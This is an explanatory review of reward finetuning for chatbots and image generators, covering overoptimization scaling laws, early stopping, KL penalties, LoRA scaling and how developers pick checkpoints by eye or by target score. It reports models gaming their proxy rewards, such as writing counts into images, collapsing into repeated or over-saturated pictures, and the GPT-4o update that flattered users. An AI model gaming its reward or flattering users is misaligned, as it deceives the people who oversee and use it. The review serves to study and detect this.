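# Human eyeballing as the last check on reward-finetuned models

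## What is reward finetuning, and why must someone decide when to stop?

Reward finetuning means training a pretrained generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, further to raise the numerical score its outputs receive. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate a large body of text or pictures. People usually want something narrower, such as a useful answer or an attractive image, and a score lets developers train for that directly. But the score only approximates what people want, and if training goes on long enough, it can keep rising while the outputs get worse. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop and which saved version of the model to keep, often by looking at samples. This is informally called eyeballing or, more formally, human inspection, which means that people look at outputs and judge them without a fixed scoring procedure.

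### Generate, score, update

Reward finetuning repeats three steps: the model generates outputs, the scorer gives each one a number, and an update changes the model's weights (the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

In each round, a language model writes several responses to each prompt in a batch. Suppose four responses to one prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, for an average of 0.5. A common update rule, used in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026), subtracts the average from each score, which gives the best response +0.3 and the worst −0.3. It then adjusts the model's weights to make responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. The slightly changed model writes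 new responses, and the process repeats. The model can learn from the scores alone, without being shown a good answer.

The number can come from a fixed rule, such as checking the final answer against a known one; from another language model prompted to act as a judge; or from a reward model, which is usually trained on human preferences to score outputs. To build a reward model, developers show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a score R so that the probability of a person preferring response a to response b is 1/(1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))). A response that scores one point higher than another therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. Only the difference between scores matters, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

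Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator in this literature, make a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. The picture can be scored only once it is finished. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats each of 50 denoising steps as a separate decision and credits the final score to all of them. Its method, DDPO, makes 256 images per round and can use any score, even the image's size as a JPEG file. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) uses a more direct method when the scorer is itself a neural network. It calculates how a small change in the image would alter the score and carries that calculation back through the denoising steps to the model's weights. This raised scores from an aesthetics predictor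 more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did. As training continued, the images first improved, then collapsed into near-copies of one high-scoring picture.

### A score that stands in for quality

Training optimizes a score called the proxy reward. Every proxy so far has had gaps. The LAION aesthetics predictor, which Black and colleagues used, is based on 176,000 human ratings of images, but it doesn't take the prompt as input, so a model can raise its score while ignoring what the user asked for. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. When Black and colleagues rewarded pictures for showing the right number of animals, as judged by a vision-language model, the model trained with DDPO learned to write the number into the image. One sample has the words "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of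 eight turtles.

The turtles are a case of reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward through a flaw in it instead of through better outputs. Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher proxy reward still brings better outputs. Many papers use the two terms interchangeably, but overoptimization is about how far a run has gone, while reward hacking is about how the score went up. A run can contain hacking while its outputs are still improving on average, and average quality can fall without any single trick that an observer could point to. Both differ from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that an over-optimized model really has got better at the proxy, even on new prompts, but the metric "was never quite right".

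Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show this in a small table in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*. They trained an image model only on CLIP, a score for how well an image matches its text. At step 200, CLIP was up 3.4% and two scores that predict human preference had barely moved. By step 400, CLIP was up 7.3% from the start, while the preference scores were down 2.8% and 4.4%. Someone watching only the CLIP curve would have seen improvement throughout and missed this decline.

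Developers guard against this by saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Early stopping means ending training before the reward peaks, or going back to a checkpoint from before the peak. To do this well, developers need to know when the outputs were best, which they can't determine from the proxy reward.

### Measuring the peak with a substitute for people

People could find where quality peaks by judging a model's responses at many points during training, but this takes a great many judgments because the differences between neighbouring points are small. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion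 parameters on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold score along the way. Because the gold score is always available in this artificial setup, one can see when it diverges from the proxy score.

They optimized with ordinary reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling involves no training; the model generates n responses, and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. A larger n means harder optimization.

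To put both on one axis, they used the KL divergence to measure how far a model had moved from where it began. For a single output, the log ratio is the logarithm of the probability the trained model gives it divided by the probability the starting model gave it. The KL divergence is the average log ratio over the trained model's own outputs, and it is zero when nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 gives a KL of about 6. Lambert notes that researchers follow this number closely during training, partly because a very large value can mean a bug.

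Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and R for the gold score relative to the starting model, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fit their data:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly it then declines. Both depend on the reward model. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality kept rising for longer under optimization. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to the proxy scoring outputs unlike any it was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

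The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen from data up to n = 1,000, and it held when it was then tested up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, a known defect that means it cannot describe the very first steps of training.

These curves show averages, and the scores for a single prompt are much messier. One example from the paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Among 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, and the gold score was back up at 0.55. The scores for this one riddle don't show where the average gold score peaks.

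### A worked example

With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning curve is R = d(1 − 0.5 log d). Its derivative is zero when log d = 1, so true quality peaks at d = e, a KL divergence of about 7.4. It returns to its starting level when 1 − 0.5 log d = 0, at d = e², or a KL of about 54.6. Gao and colleagues could not find a good formula for the proxy reward, but at high KL it seemed to grow roughly linearly with d. For simplicity, the last column below sets it equal to d.

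| d | KL divergence | True quality R | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 | 2.00 |
| 2.72 (e) | 7.4 | 1.36 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 | 5.00 |
| 7.39 (e²) | 54.6 | 0.00 | 7.39 |

By the last row the proxy reward is higher than ever and the training has achieved nothing.

The curve of true quality is flat near its peak. Between a KL of 4 and a KL of 16, true quality stays within a tenth of its maximum, while the proxy doubles. Stopping somewhat early or late therefore does little harm, but the exact peak is hard to find by looking because the checkpoints around it will look much alike.

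The decline after the peak also takes fewer training steps than the KL column may suggest. For any α and β, this curve returns to zero at e times the distance d at which it peaks. In the experiments, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that peaked at step 1,000 would then be back where it started by about step 2,700.

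### Why the formula cannot pick the stopping point

To calculate the peak, d = e^(α/β − 1), early in a run and stop there, a developer would have to fit α and β to measurements of true quality. Gao and colleagues had those measurements because they defined true quality themselves. A developer with a real product can compute the proxy reward easily, but the formula needs human judgments, which are scarce.

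A handful of judgments would not be enough either, because the peak is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, the peak comes at a KL of 7.4 if β is 0.5, 20 if β is 0.4, and 3.8 if β is 0.6. At a KL of 1, the logarithm is zero, so true quality equals α whatever β is. Judgments from around that point in the run therefore give almost no information about when the decline will come. Estimating β requires judging outputs from later in the run, and the clearest evidence comes from after the peak.

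One alternative is to stop when the proxy levels off. *Critical-State RL* (2026) includes a toy simulation in which true reward peaks at 0.565 around step 10. The rule stopped training at step 9 on average when applied to true reward and at step 19 when applied to the proxy. Stopping later lowered true reward only slightly, from 0.560 to 0.547, whereas continuing to step 60 lowered it to 0.449. This is reassuring only as far as the simulation resembles real training, and its proxy levels off by design. A proxy that keeps rising in a straight line, as in the table above, would never trigger the rule.

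### Does a penalty on distance solve it?

A common safeguard is to penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. Training then maximizes the proxy reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the starting model, where λ is a weight that the developer sets. A large enough λ keeps the model close to its starting point.

Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of this penalty and found that true quality depended only on the KL the model reached. The penalty made runs settle earlier, and its effect on the gold score was "akin to early stopping". They warned that the result could be sensitive to their training settings. Black and colleagues still relied on this result when they left the penalty out and chose their checkpoints by hand.

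Later evidence on images is mixed. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) agree with Gao and colleagues. The penalty slowed the rise of the reward, but runs with and without it showed similar hacking once they had reached similar rewards. *PRDP* (2024) suggests that a penalty does help. After 250 epochs of training on the aesthetics predictor, DDPO without a penalty produced similar images for every prompt, while PRDP, which has a penalty built in, still produced images that matched the prompt. The two results may be compatible, since a penalty that only slows the drift would also look protective after a fixed amount of training. PRDP and DDPO are also different algorithms, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

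Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a higher proxy reward brings real gains depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. If such errors are rare enough (a "light-tailed" distribution), loosening the penalty can bring real gains without limit. If they are more common ("heavy-tailed"), some models can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even with the penalty. Kwa et al. found that the reward models they tested looked light-tailed, but they expect that future ones may not be.

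Ackermann and colleagues report that some developers have dropped the penalty when a rule computes the score, because the penalty slows training. Where the penalty stays, someone has to choose λ, which is another form of deciding when to stop.

### What later work has changed

The rise and fall has held up well in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted those verdicts too, but a plain quadratic in d did about as well, so the exact formula may matter less than the shape. The problem can also occur when the reward is scored by rule. *ARMOR* (2026) describes late-stage training on mathematics in which the reward keeps increasing while accuracy on validation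 problems collapses.

Gao and colleagues had no clean law for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Raising K far beyond log M adds no gain and risks overoptimization. They repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak quality far better than M or the square root of M, though for the smallest proxies it was hard to distinguish from log M.

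The law implies that adding data helps slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the square root of log M by only about 40%. It also gives a rough idea of how a KL budget should grow with the data. It does not give a stopping point, because the full version contains a constant for how well comparisons carry over from one prompt to another, and nobody knows that constant for a real product. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by actually training the model.

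In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues present the most direct challenge to the need for stopping. They scored outputs with several reward models at once, added a small KL penalty, and trained for 10,000 steps without a decline. They concluded that early stopping was no longer necessary, though their experiment again included a gold model. Lambert lists ensembles among the things that help, but still regards overoptimization as unavoidable when the reward is a learned model.

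### Where a person can step in

The first chance to intervene comes before training, when someone chooses the rewards and their weights. Liang and colleagues trained an image model on GenEval, which checks whether the right objects are present, and the resulting images had the right objects but no backgrounds. Adding a human-preference score restored the backgrounds. The model could still come to rely on shortcuts if trained long enough, so they kept early stopping as a safeguard. Ba and colleagues point out that setting the weights takes a lot of compute. Setting λ does too. In *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a λ of 10 gave high-quality images from one version of Stable Diffusion but broke another, which did best at 0.1. Each value tried required a separate run of 32 GPU-hours, after which someone had to compare the pictures.

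Someone can stop the run while it is underway, but that is the hardest time to judge well, because people can recognize the peak only after it has passed.

Picking a checkpoint after training is easier than deciding when to stop during it, because the whole run is available. If the developer saved copies often enough, training too long wastes only computing time. The developer still has to tell the copies apart, and they differ little near the top of the curve.

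The last decision is whether to release the chosen model, which depends on whether it is better than the one people already use. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls for human judgments kept out of training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. Someone then has to weigh the results against each other. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 turned out to flatter its users to an extreme degree. Before its release, the benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred it, but expert testers had said that it "felt off", as Lambert recounts in the RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*.

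## How do image-generation researchers choose a checkpoint?

Researchers who finetune image generators often produce pictures from several saved copies of the model and keep one from before the pictures went bad. Others take the first checkpoint to reach a target reward, or keep the final checkpoint and reduce the effect of the finetuning afterwards. Each approach requires researchers to decide something the reward doesn't determine, such as what counts as a bad picture or how high to set the target.

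Many more researchers now have to choose a checkpoint than a few years ago. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts over 200 papers that followed Flow-GRPO, most of them since mid-2025. Flow-GRPO adapted GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, to image generators. It raised one model's score on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the right objects, from 63% to 95%.

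### The last checkpoint before the images deteriorate

Black and colleagues, who developed DDPO, knew of no general method for preventing overoptimization, so they "manually identified the last checkpoint before a model began to deteriorate". They did this separately for each training method they compared. They used the chosen checkpoints for the paper's sample images, but the choice didn't affect the reward curves.

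To apply this rule, someone has to judge what deterioration looks like. Black and colleagues don't report how many images they looked at, how many people looked, or what they counted as deterioration, so another group could follow the same rule and pick a different checkpoint.

For some rewards this hardly matters. One of their rewards was the image's JPEG file size, with the resolution fixed at 512 by 512 pixels. JPEG compression saves space on smooth and regular areas, which random noise lacks, so noise makes a very large file. At first the model added sharp edges and fine texture to recognizable animals, but eventually it produced only noise. With this reward, a checkpoint that still draws animals hasn't finished optimizing, and almost anyone could see when the animals disappeared. Clark and colleagues pushed a similar reward too far and got an octopus with more than eight arms, which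 is easier to miss.

The counting reward, which led to the mislabelled turtles, takes a little more care to check by eye. It compares the prompt with a description of the picture by LLaVA, a vision-language model, and that description can include a number written in the picture. An observer will notice the odd lettering but has to count the animals to discover that the number is wrong.

Changes of style are harder to judge. When Black and colleagues trained a model on prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", its pictures followed the prompts much more faithfully, but nearly all of them also became more like cartoons, though the researchers had not designed the reward to favor cartoons. They suggest that most pictures of such scenes in the original training data were illustrations, or that LLaVA recognizes simple cartoons more easily. The first explanation would make the change a side effect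 of learning to draw the scene, and the second would make it a mild case of reward hacking, but the pictures look the same either way. Before finetuning, the model never drew a dolphin riding a bike, so an observer has to decide whether a cartoon of the right scene is better than a photograph of the wrong one.

Overoptimization can also start at different times for different prompts. In another experiment, Black and colleagues trained one model on four prompts and checked it with a second scorer. Within 25,000 scored images, or about 98 training rounds of 256 images each, they found significant overoptimization on "four wolves in the park" but not on the other three prompts, which included "a dog on the moon". In a run like this, the last good checkpoint for the wolf prompt may come well before the one for the dog prompt.

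### Turning the finetuning down

Clark and colleagues looked for a way to reduce the damage without going back to an earlier checkpoint. Their method, DRaFT, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model's weights alone and trains a small addition to them. It works as follows:

1. A layer of the original model multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, which gives Wx.
2. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer now gives Wx + BAx. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, W contains a million numbers, while B and A with an inner dimension of 8 contain 16,000 between them.
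3. Reward finetuning changes only B and A, so everything the model learns from the reward is in BA.
4. After training, someone multiplies the addition by a number α, which gives Wx + αBAx. Setting α to 0 restores the original model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully finetuned one.

For example, if finetuning adds 0.8 to a layer output that was 2.0 in the original model, an α of 0.75 reduces the addition to 0.6, giving 2.6. Researchers can try another α without further training by generating a new batch of pictures. As Clark and colleagues raised α, the pictures moved smoothly from the original model's style towards the style the reward favoured.

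Early stopping selects a checkpoint saved during training, whereas LoRA scaling moves along a straight line, in the space of the LoRA weights, from the finished model back towards the original. Training may never have come near that line, so an α of 0.75 is not the same as a checkpoint from three quarters of the way through the run.

Clark and colleagues compared LoRA scaling with early stopping and a KL penalty. They trained models to raise HPSv2, a score that predicts which images people will prefer, and measured the results with PickScore, a similar score built from different human judgments. They tested early stopping by evaluating checkpoints from across the run, and the KL penalty by training a separate model at each of several strengths. LoRA scaling worked best. It also took less compute than the KL penalty because it avoided those extra runs, and a large run took about eight hours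 on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

The comparison used no human judgments, though. HPSv2 and PickScore are both finetuned from OpenCLIP-H, so they may well share flaws. If training on HPSv2 exploited a shared flaw, PickScore might not detect it. The result is good evidence that scaling reduces overfitting to one scorer, but weaker evidence that people would like the scaled model's pictures best.

For their largest model, Clark and colleagues combined three rewards, with a weight of 10 on PickScore, 2 on HPSv2 and 0.05 on the LAION aesthetics predictor. These weights differ so much partly because the rewards differ greatly in how strongly they affect the model. In a footnote, they say they chose the values for sample quality after trying a few settings. For the sample images they displayed, they scaled the LoRA weights by 0.75 to reduce overfitting to the reward, but they don't explain why they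 chose 0.75.

Clark and colleagues call these images "uncurated", meaning that they didn't pick out the best ones. But they had already scaled down the model's finetuning and chosen its reward weights by looking at samples, so the model itself wasn't free of cherry-picking. The paper also includes uncurated samples from models trained on HPSv2 alone and on PickScore alone, which they describe as less diverse and less photorealistic. The combined model's images look better, but it differs from the other two in both its rewards and its scaling, so the comparison doesn't show how much the 0.75 scaling contributed.

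### What overoptimized images look like

Researchers who know how a particular reward tends to distort images can look for that distortion. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with two different scorers. With HPSv2, the images collapsed at around step 160, with severely over-saturated colours, while the score kept rising. With UnifiedReward, a multimodal language model that scores images, the images gradually shifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

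Looking for the last good checkpoint works much better when the pictures change suddenly than when they darken slowly. Someone comparing pictures from before and after step 160 could hardly miss the sudden change. During a slow darkening, each checkpoint looks much like the one before it. Comparing every checkpoint with the original model would make the drift easier to see, but someone would still have to decide how dark is too dark.

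Wang and colleagues attribute both failures largely to how GRPO scales scores. GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each image's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. If four images score 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283, the best gets +1.34 and the worst gets −1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give the same values. Training therefore pushes as hard on tiny differences, which may be noise, as on large ones. HPSv2 scores were bunched more tightly than UnifiedReward scores, which fits with the earlier collapse.

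Wang and colleagues' remedy, Pref-GRPO, compares the images in a group two at a time and rewards each image with the share of comparisons it wins. The images kept the original model's style during long training. Wang and colleagues also tried turning UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates, and this alone greatly reduced the darkening.

That last result is hard to explain by bunched scores alone. If the four images above win 0, 1, 2 and 3 of their three comparisons, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and dividing by the standard deviation again gives values from −1.34 to +1.34. Close scores are stretched just as much as before. Win rates may help because they limit how much a single outlying score can count. The remedy makes stopping late less harmful, at least with these scorers.

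Wang and colleagues got little warning of problems from the scores they kept out of training. The model trained on HPSv2 produced over-saturated pictures but scored higher than the original on PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetics predictor. Its overall score fell from 61.3 to 58.8 on their benchmark for how well images follow detailed prompts. The largest drop, from 83.9 to 75.2, was in following the requested style.

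Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) made a more systematic catalogue in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained another generator, Janus-Pro, for about 3,000 steps with different rewards and inspected the pictures. HPSv2 led first to vivid backgrounds and striking colours, then to over-saturated images with misshapen and misplaced objects. Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present, led to simple scenes with the objects in the middle. So did ORM, a multimodal language model finetuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. Both made the pictures match their prompts better but look less varied and less realistic. Combining HPSv2 with Grounding DINO helped somewhat, but the colours stayed too strong.

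The table brings these signs together with the ones from earlier papers.

| Reward | What it measures | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Large JPEG file | File size | Fine-grained noise (Black and colleagues) |
| Small JPEG file | File size | Missing backgrounds and smoothed objects (Black and colleagues) |
| LLaVA description, for counting | Similarity between description and prompt | Number words written in the picture (Black and colleagues) |
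| LAION aesthetics predictor | Predicted human rating | Drawings instead of photographs (Black and colleagues), then near-identical images (Clark and colleagues) |
| HPSv2 | Predicted human preference | Over-saturated colours (Wang and colleagues; Hong and colleagues) |
| UnifiedReward | Image quality and match with the prompt | Unnaturally dark images (Wang and colleagues) |
| Grounding DINO or ORM | Match with the prompt | Simple scenes with centred objects (Hong and colleagues) |

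The signs seem more consistent across models than their timing. HPSv2 produced over-saturated colours in both FLUX.1-dev and Janus-Pro. But the FLUX.1-dev images collapsed at around step 160, while Hong and colleagues' measurements didn't collapse until shortly after step 1,200. The two groups used different models and settings, so a developer can't copy a stopping step from another paper.

Hong and colleagues also found structural flaws under every reward they tried. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had duplicated limbs, and in one picture a human body merged with a bear's head. To find out why training didn't remove these flaws, they collected 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one with visible artifacts. They then checked which picture each scorer rated higher, counting a tie as half right. HPSv2 got 53%, about chance, and the LAION aesthetics predictor got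 42%. The best existing scorer, ImageReward, got 68%. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs, which makes sense because a detector checks whether an object is present, not whether it is well formed.

Hong and colleagues treat these broken structures as reward hacking, but their evidence fits at least as well with rewards that simply don't penalize artifacts. They built an artifact scorer, which got 80% on the same pairs, and used it to track the training runs. None of the existing rewards meaningfully improved its scores. This shows that training failed to remove artifacts, but the original Janus-Pro may already have drawn bent rackets. Someone who sees only the finetuned model's pictures could easily blame the reward for a flaw that existed before finetuning.

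The original model's pictures also help researchers judge whether finetuning has made the model worse. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o grade images for realism, visual appeal and consistency with the prompt. The one-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro improved on all three after training on HPSv2, and its realism rose from 0.36 to 0.45. The seven-billion-parameter version, which was more realistic to begin with, became more visually appealing, but its realism fell from 0.55 to 0.47 and its consistency fell slightly. If GPT-4o's grades are roughly right, over-saturated colours are a reason to look for an earlier checkpoint, but they don't prove that the finetuned model is worse than the original.

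### What one image cannot show

Most of the signs in the table are visible in a single picture, but checking for lost diversity requires generating several pictures from the same prompt. A finetuned model may draw an excellent zebra but repeat the same one every time.

Fixed seeds help expose this. The seed is a number that determines the random noise a diffusion model starts from. If the prompt, seed and other settings stay the same, a checkpoint will normally produce the same picture each time, so any difference between two checkpoints' pictures must come from their weights. Black and colleagues show training as a row of pictures made from one prompt and one seed at successive stages.

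A row like this shows when the colours or the style changed, but it shows little about diversity because it has only one picture from each checkpoint. To check diversity, an observer can stack rows from different seeds into a grid, with one checkpoint per column. Each row then shows how training changed one picture, and each column shows how varied one checkpoint's pictures are. If diversity is collapsing, the pictures within each column become more alike in the later columns, even though each picture may look better than the one to its left.

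*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (Passaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using the prompt "A zebra to the right of a fire hydrant". It shows pictures from several seeds for the original Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a version finetuned with a method called RAM, and a version finetuned with the paper's own method, DFR. The RAM pictures are noticeably more alike than the original model's, and the DFR pictures keep more of the variety.

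Passaro and colleagues also measured diversity using DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of visual similarity. DreamSim turns each image into a list of numbers, which can be compared to calculate how similar two images are. Diversity is one minus the average similarity, so a model that always produces the same image scores zero. They generated 64 images per prompt, which makes 2,016 possible pairs, far more than anyone would compare by eye.

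The original model had a diversity of 0.302 on the GenEval prompts. After finetuning to a GenEval score of about 0.95, the Flow-GRPO model had 0.155 and a model finetuned with another method, AWM, had 0.095. The two finetuned models were about equally good at putting the right objects in the picture, but Flow-GRPO had lost about half of the original diversity and AWM more than two thirds. Diversity also fell on DrawBench, a set of prompts not used in finetuning, from 0.274 to 0.189 for Flow-GRPO and to 0.132 for AWM. A grid of images from unrelated prompts could therefore also reveal the loss.

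Passaro and colleagues point out that scores such as ImageReward and PickScore can't detect a loss of variety, because they are calculated for each image separately. A model that produces the same excellent zebra every time would still score well. The researchers therefore report these scores but don't use them to measure reward hacking. A person who looks at only one picture per prompt can't detect the repetition either.

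A grid also needs the right prompts. Clark and colleagues found that their finetuned model sometimes drew detailed images when the prompt asked for a simple drawing. Someone who tested it only on elaborate scenes would have missed this, so it helps to include prompts for things the reward is likely to score badly, such as a plain sketch, a dull grey street or an empty room. The prompts also need to differ from one another to show whether the model has started to ignore them, as DDPO's did after long training on the aesthetics predictor.

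Once diversity has collapsed, it's hard to restore with small changes to the reward. Clark and colleagues tried randomly switching off parts of the aesthetics predictor during training, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Even when they switched off 95% of it, the images became nearly identical. When they also rewarded the model for making the images in a batch different from each other, the images became more varied, but they were overly stylized and had lower aesthetic scores.

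DFR develops the second idea further. One version gives each image a bonus equal to its average distance from the model's other images for the same prompt, minus its average distance from the original model's images. If the first distance is 3 and the second is 5, the bonus is −2. The first part discourages repetition, and the second stops the model from becoming varied in ways that the original never was. At a GenEval score of 0.95, this version had a diversity of 0.200, compared with 0.184 for the best version of RAM. A version that rewards only differences between images, as measured by DreamSim, reached 0.218. Even the best version kept less than three quarters of the original diversity, so an observer would still have a loss of variety to look for.

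### The first checkpoint to reach a target

Passaro and colleagues chose checkpoints by reward rather than by eye. They set a target in advance, such as 0.95 on GenEval, and took the first checkpoint to reach it. They trained each setting with three random seeds and counted it as reaching the target only if all three runs did. They reasoned that reward hacking usually gets worse as training goes on, so comparing two methods at different rewards would confuse differences in quality with differences in how far each had trained.

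Black and colleagues took the latest checkpoint that still looked acceptable, while Passaro and colleagues did almost the reverse, taking the earliest one that scored high enough. Choosing by eye lets each method appear at its best, but researchers may favour their own method by searching more patiently for a good checkpoint from it than from a rival's. With a fixed target score, researchers can't switch to a more flattering checkpoint after seeing the pictures, and they can compare what each method lost in reaching that score.

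Checkpoints with the same reward can differ greatly in how far they have moved from the original model, so the reward alone can't distinguish them. In a second task, Passaro and colleagues trained the model to write legible text in its pictures, with a target reward of 0.96. They measured how far the finetuned model's images had moved from the original's with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average features of two sets of images and how those features vary. RAM reached the target at a distance of 219 with a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, and at 137 with a stronger penalty.

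Repeated runs of the same method can also produce different images at the same target reward, so it's worth looking at checkpoints from more than one run. With RAM's weakest penalty on GenEval, the distance averaged 133 across the three runs, with a standard deviation of 16.

The rule also depends on how often researchers save the model. For a method called RSM, the GenEval score jumped from 0.94 at one checkpoint to 0.97 at the next. Passaro and colleagues used the first, which was closer to the target though still below it. Some settings never reach the target. With a strong enough penalty, RAM peaked at 0.94, so that setting was left out of the comparison, however good its pictures may have been.

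These problems are small when comparing methods. When choosing a model to release, the threshold has a more basic weakness. It is set on the proxy reward, so it can select a checkpoint that reached 0.95 by exploiting the scorer. Flow-GRPO had already reached 95% on GenEval, which makes 0.95 a natural point for comparing later methods with it. A user might still prefer the same model at 0.90, which may draw the wrong number of zebras a little more often but can still draw more than one kind of zebra.

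## How do language-model developers choose a checkpoint?

In published accounts, language-model developers usually use scores to narrow the choice of checkpoints, and people then compare or try out the remaining ones. Early teams relied on reward models and paid raters, while later teams rely more on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Most of these accounts explain the scores much better than they explain how people examined the outputs.

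Developers also face this choice several times per model, because each stage of post-training, the work that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant, starts from a checkpoint that someone picked from an earlier stage. Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, says industrial post-training has "a shocking number of stages", with developers forking and merging models along the way.

### Early practice: reward scores, KL penalties and paid raters

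Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI models to summarize Reddit posts. To find out how far they could optimize against a reward model, they trained models with different KL penalties and asked paid labelers to compare the models' summaries with ones written by people. Light optimization improved the summaries, but further optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. Gao and colleagues later found the same rise and fall using a gold reward model in place of the labelers.

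That experiment measured the effect of the penalty, but it used an earlier reward model, and the settings for the main runs rested partly on judgment. Stiennon and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of 0.05 and trained for a million episodes, each a single generated summary. They chose the learning rates, which set the size of each update, from "small amounts of experimentation and rough model size extrapolation". Their list of settings gives no rule for deriving 0.05 from the labelers' comparisons. Finetuning the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, so they could hardly have tried many settings in full. They set aside 1,913 posts for choosing between models during development and excluded them from the final evaluation. Otherwise, a model that won partly by luck on those posts would have looked better than it was.

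OpenAI used human ratings more directly for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The researchers first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers written by people, for 16 passes over the data. The model was overfitting after one pass, as measured by how well it predicted answers it had not trained on. But its reward-model score and human ratings kept improving, so the researchers used the reward-model score to select this first model.

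For the reinforcement-learning stage, they tried several learning rates, had labelers rate the outputs from 1 to 7, and took the checkpoints with the highest ratings as their final models. They compared KL penalty weights the same way. Weights of 0 and 2 gave poor results, and the best values were around 0.01 and 0.02. They chose by measurement rather than eyeballing, since the labelers answered fixed questions on a fixed scale.

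The researchers relied on judgment where measurement would have taken too many resources. They tried only two learning rates on the largest model to limit the computation required. They found that longer training didn't help the smallest model, but left open whether it would help larger ones. They chose how much pretraining data to mix in as a compromise between quality and training time.

Meta moved most of the comparisons from people back to reward models. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model, RLHF-V1 to V5. For each version, Meta's researchers trained several variants and selected among them by reward score, which was cheaper and faster than human evaluation. Human raters then checked the major versions. To guard against overoptimization, the researchers also used a more general reward model trained on public data. They had not seen reward scores diverge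 from human preferences. As a last check, they included answers from both the old and the new model in the next round of human labeling.

Meta ran reinforcement learning for 200 to 400 iterations per run and used "evaluations on held-out prompts for early stopping" within each run. In that passage, the researchers don't specify which evaluations they used or how large a drop would end a run. One iteration took about 330 seconds on the 70-billion-parameter model, so a run lasted between 18 and 37 hours, and someone could have read samples during it.

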